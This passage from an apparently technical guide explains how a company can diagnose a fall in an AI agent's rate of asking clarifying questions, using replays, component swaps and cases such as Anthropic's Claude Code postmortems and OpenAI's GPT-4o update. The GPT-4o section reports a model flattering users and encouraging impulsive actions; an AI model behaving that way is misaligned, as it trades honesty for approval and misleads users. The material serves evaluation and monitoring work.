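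The top-left cell checks the replay itself. The old system should again ask on about 70% of its own tasks. If it asks on 64%, something about the replay is lowering the rate, perhaps because tools or files no longer behave as they did during the original sessions. The company should fix the replay before it interprets the other cells.

### Swapping one part at a time

The replay shows that the system has changed but not which part. To find out, the company restores the week-1 version of one part at a time and replays the 400 tasks again.

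| System | Tasks on which it asks | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Week 6, unchanged | 254 | 63.5% |
| With the week-1 memory | 257 | 64.3% |
| With the week-1 tools | 255 | 63.8% |
| With the week-1 reasoning and temperature settings | 252 | 63.0% |
| With the week-1 system prompt | 278 | 69.5% |

The difference between two replays has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the system prompt has a clear effect. Restoring the old prompt recovers 6 of the 6.5 points, and the remaining half point is well within the noise. The company had added a line about finishing tasks promptly and introduced it to one group of customers at a time, which is why the live rate fell gradually. The company can confirm the cause by adding the line to the old system, which should lower the rate to about 63.5%.

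Single swaps can mislead when two changes interact. Suppose the new line lowers the ask rate only when the agent also reasons less. Restoring either the prompt or the reasoning setting would then bring the rate back, so each would seem to be the sole cause. If each change could lower the rate without the other, restoring only one would barely raise it, and the company might wrongly rule out both. When no single swap restores the rate, the company can restore half of the changed parts together, see whether the rate recovers, and narrow the search from there.

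### From the results to a verdict

Each of the four verdicts has its own pattern of results.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The current grader labels the stored week-1 replies differently, and consistent labels remove the fall | Measurement artefact |
| The old and current systems ask equally often on the same tasks, and as often as the company intended on each type | Persistence |
| The old and current systems ask equally often on the same tasks, but less often than intended on some types | Transfer failure |
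| The current system asks more or less often than the old one on the same tasks | Drift |

A single fall can combine several of these. In the company's case, drift from the new prompt caused part of the fall, and the growing share of contradictory instructions caused the rest. The second part counts as persistence if the company considers a 40% ask rate on those instructions acceptable, and as transfer failure if it doesn't.

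Restoring the old prompt would therefore raise the live rate only to 63.5%, because users would still be sending the week-6 mix. To raise it further, the company would have to train the agent to defer more often on contradictory instructions. Raising the deferral rate on those instructions from 40% to 80% would add another 14 points to the live rate.

### Faults that a replay can miss

Real incidents show where this procedure would have worked and where it would have struggled. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces users' complaints about Claude Code to three changes:

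| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default level of reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
| A system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | April 16 | April 20 |

All three changes were drift in the system around the model. The API was unaffected, so replaying stored tasks through it would have found nothing. A replay through Claude Code at its default settings could have revealed the lower reasoning effort. The experiment with reasoning switched off showed that reasoning effort can matter a great deal for some trained behaviours. But the replay would have missed the bug if it ran each session without a pause, because the bug started only after a session had been idle for an hour.

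The changes also overlapped. Between March 26 and April 7, restoring the old effort setting would have left the bug in place. Anthropic says each change affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

The company's swap test closely resembles how Anthropic assessed the prompt line that set a 25-word limit between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It says the line hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. These tests measured the quality of Claude's work, not how often it asked questions, but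 the word limit could plausibly discourage clarifying questions too.

Some faults are in the hardware and software that run a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs from August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and could exclude the most likely token from consideration.

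The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so about three tasks in a replay of 400 would go to the wrong servers. Even if the agent never asked on those three, the ask rate would fall by only about half a percentage point. A routine change to how traffic was distributed then made the problem worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. A few users could therefore have a much worse agent while the average barely changed, and a replay from a single account could miss the fault.

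Swapping parts would also have been difficult, because the compiler bug came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. An older workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the original problem. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The company could similarly send its replay through the same route as real traffic, from many accounts, and compare ask rates by server as well as by type of task.

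### When the model itself changes

In April 2025, a change to GPT-4o's weights altered its behaviour in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

Before release, the model's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement. Similarly, a replay can detect only what its grader checks for. If the company's grader had checked only whether each task was finished, it would have missed the 46 lost questions.

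OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial on its own. One of these changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Testing each change separately before release would therefore not have been enough.

The repair also shows how a swap test can mislead. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and then restored the previous model. The prompt had not caused the fault, even though changing it helped. A company can infer the cause from an improvement only if it restored an old part exactly as it was. If it adds a new instruction to ask more questions and the ask rate rises, it has found a useful remedy but still doesn't know what lowered the rate.

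### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model's weights can change without the model losing an ability. In the best-known dispute about this, Chen and colleagues reported in the first version of their study that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell steeply between March and June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They argued that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

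Measured accuracy can depend on the mix of tasks in the test. The revised version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But its breakdown of the answers implies that the June version of the model was right about roughly 2% of the primes and nearly all of the composites. The same model could therefore have scored anywhere from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending on the share of primes in the test.

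The two sides also tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in a range, including even numbers, which are easy to recognise as composite. This may be why the March version did well in the revised study and very badly in the reply.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a model may have an ability without displaying it on a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can easily change what a model displays, but they expect its underlying abilities to stay largely the same. The revised results fit this view fairly well. In June, GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning even when told to think step by step, and its average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the researchers did not ask for reasoning, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%. This does not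 establish that the June version could still have solved the problems, because the researchers did not get it to write out the steps.

For deferral, the distinction mainly affects the remedy. An agent that has stopped asking has drifted, whether or not it can still recognise ambiguity. The company can test that ability separately by giving the agent the 46 tasks on which it no longer asks and having it label each as clear or ambiguous. If it labels most of them correctly, without also calling clear tasks ambiguous, a change to its instructions may be enough. If it can't, it probably needs more training. Either way, users are worse off in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a frustrated user gets little comfort from knowing that the ability still exists but now needs a different prompt.

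### When another company runs the model

A company that rents its model through an API often cannot restore the old weights or see whether the provider has changed them, but it can test whether the API's replies have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a method in which an auditor chooses some prompts, collects replies from the API and from a trusted reference, and tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The study used kernel-based tests similar to the one described earlier for comparing suite and production tasks. It applied them to popular commercial APIs and released a software package and a million replies from five models.

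The main difficulty is finding a reference to compare the service against. For an open model, the company can run its own copy of the published weights. For a closed model, the only reference may be replies that the company stored earlier, which can show only whether the service has changed since then. If the provider was already serving an altered model, comparing old and new replies would not reveal the alteration.

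A statistically detectable difference may also be harmless. After the compiler bug, Anthropic replaced the faulty step with a correct one and noted that this might slightly change which unlikely tokens the model could choose. A sensitive enough test could detect that repair, but it would not show whether the ask rate had changed.

A test that finds no difference is not conclusive either. It covers only the chosen prompts, so replies to short factual questions could look the same even if the agent had stopped asking about gaps at step 40 of a job. Sticky routing could send all of an auditor's requests to healthy servers. An API test also leaves out the company's own prompt, tools and memory, so it would have missed the added line in the worked example. Finally, the sample may be too small to detect the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews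 five studies that tracked models from the outside, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and notes that none states how small a change it could have detected.

The company should therefore use its own ambiguous and clear tasks as the prompts, and test the ask rate and over-asking rate directly as well as the text of the replies. Unlike a general test, which has to detect differences of every kind, the paired test targets changes in deferral. If the general test finds a difference but the ask rate stays within a margin set in advance, the provider has probably changed something that does not affect deferral on those tasks.

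If the provider offers dated versions of a model, the company should use one instead of a name that the provider can redirect to a new version. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison only because OpenAI still offered both the March and the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2023 that OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months. Before the provider retires a version, the company should replay its stored tasks on both the old and the new one, with everything else unchanged, because it won't be able to switch back to the old weights afterwards.
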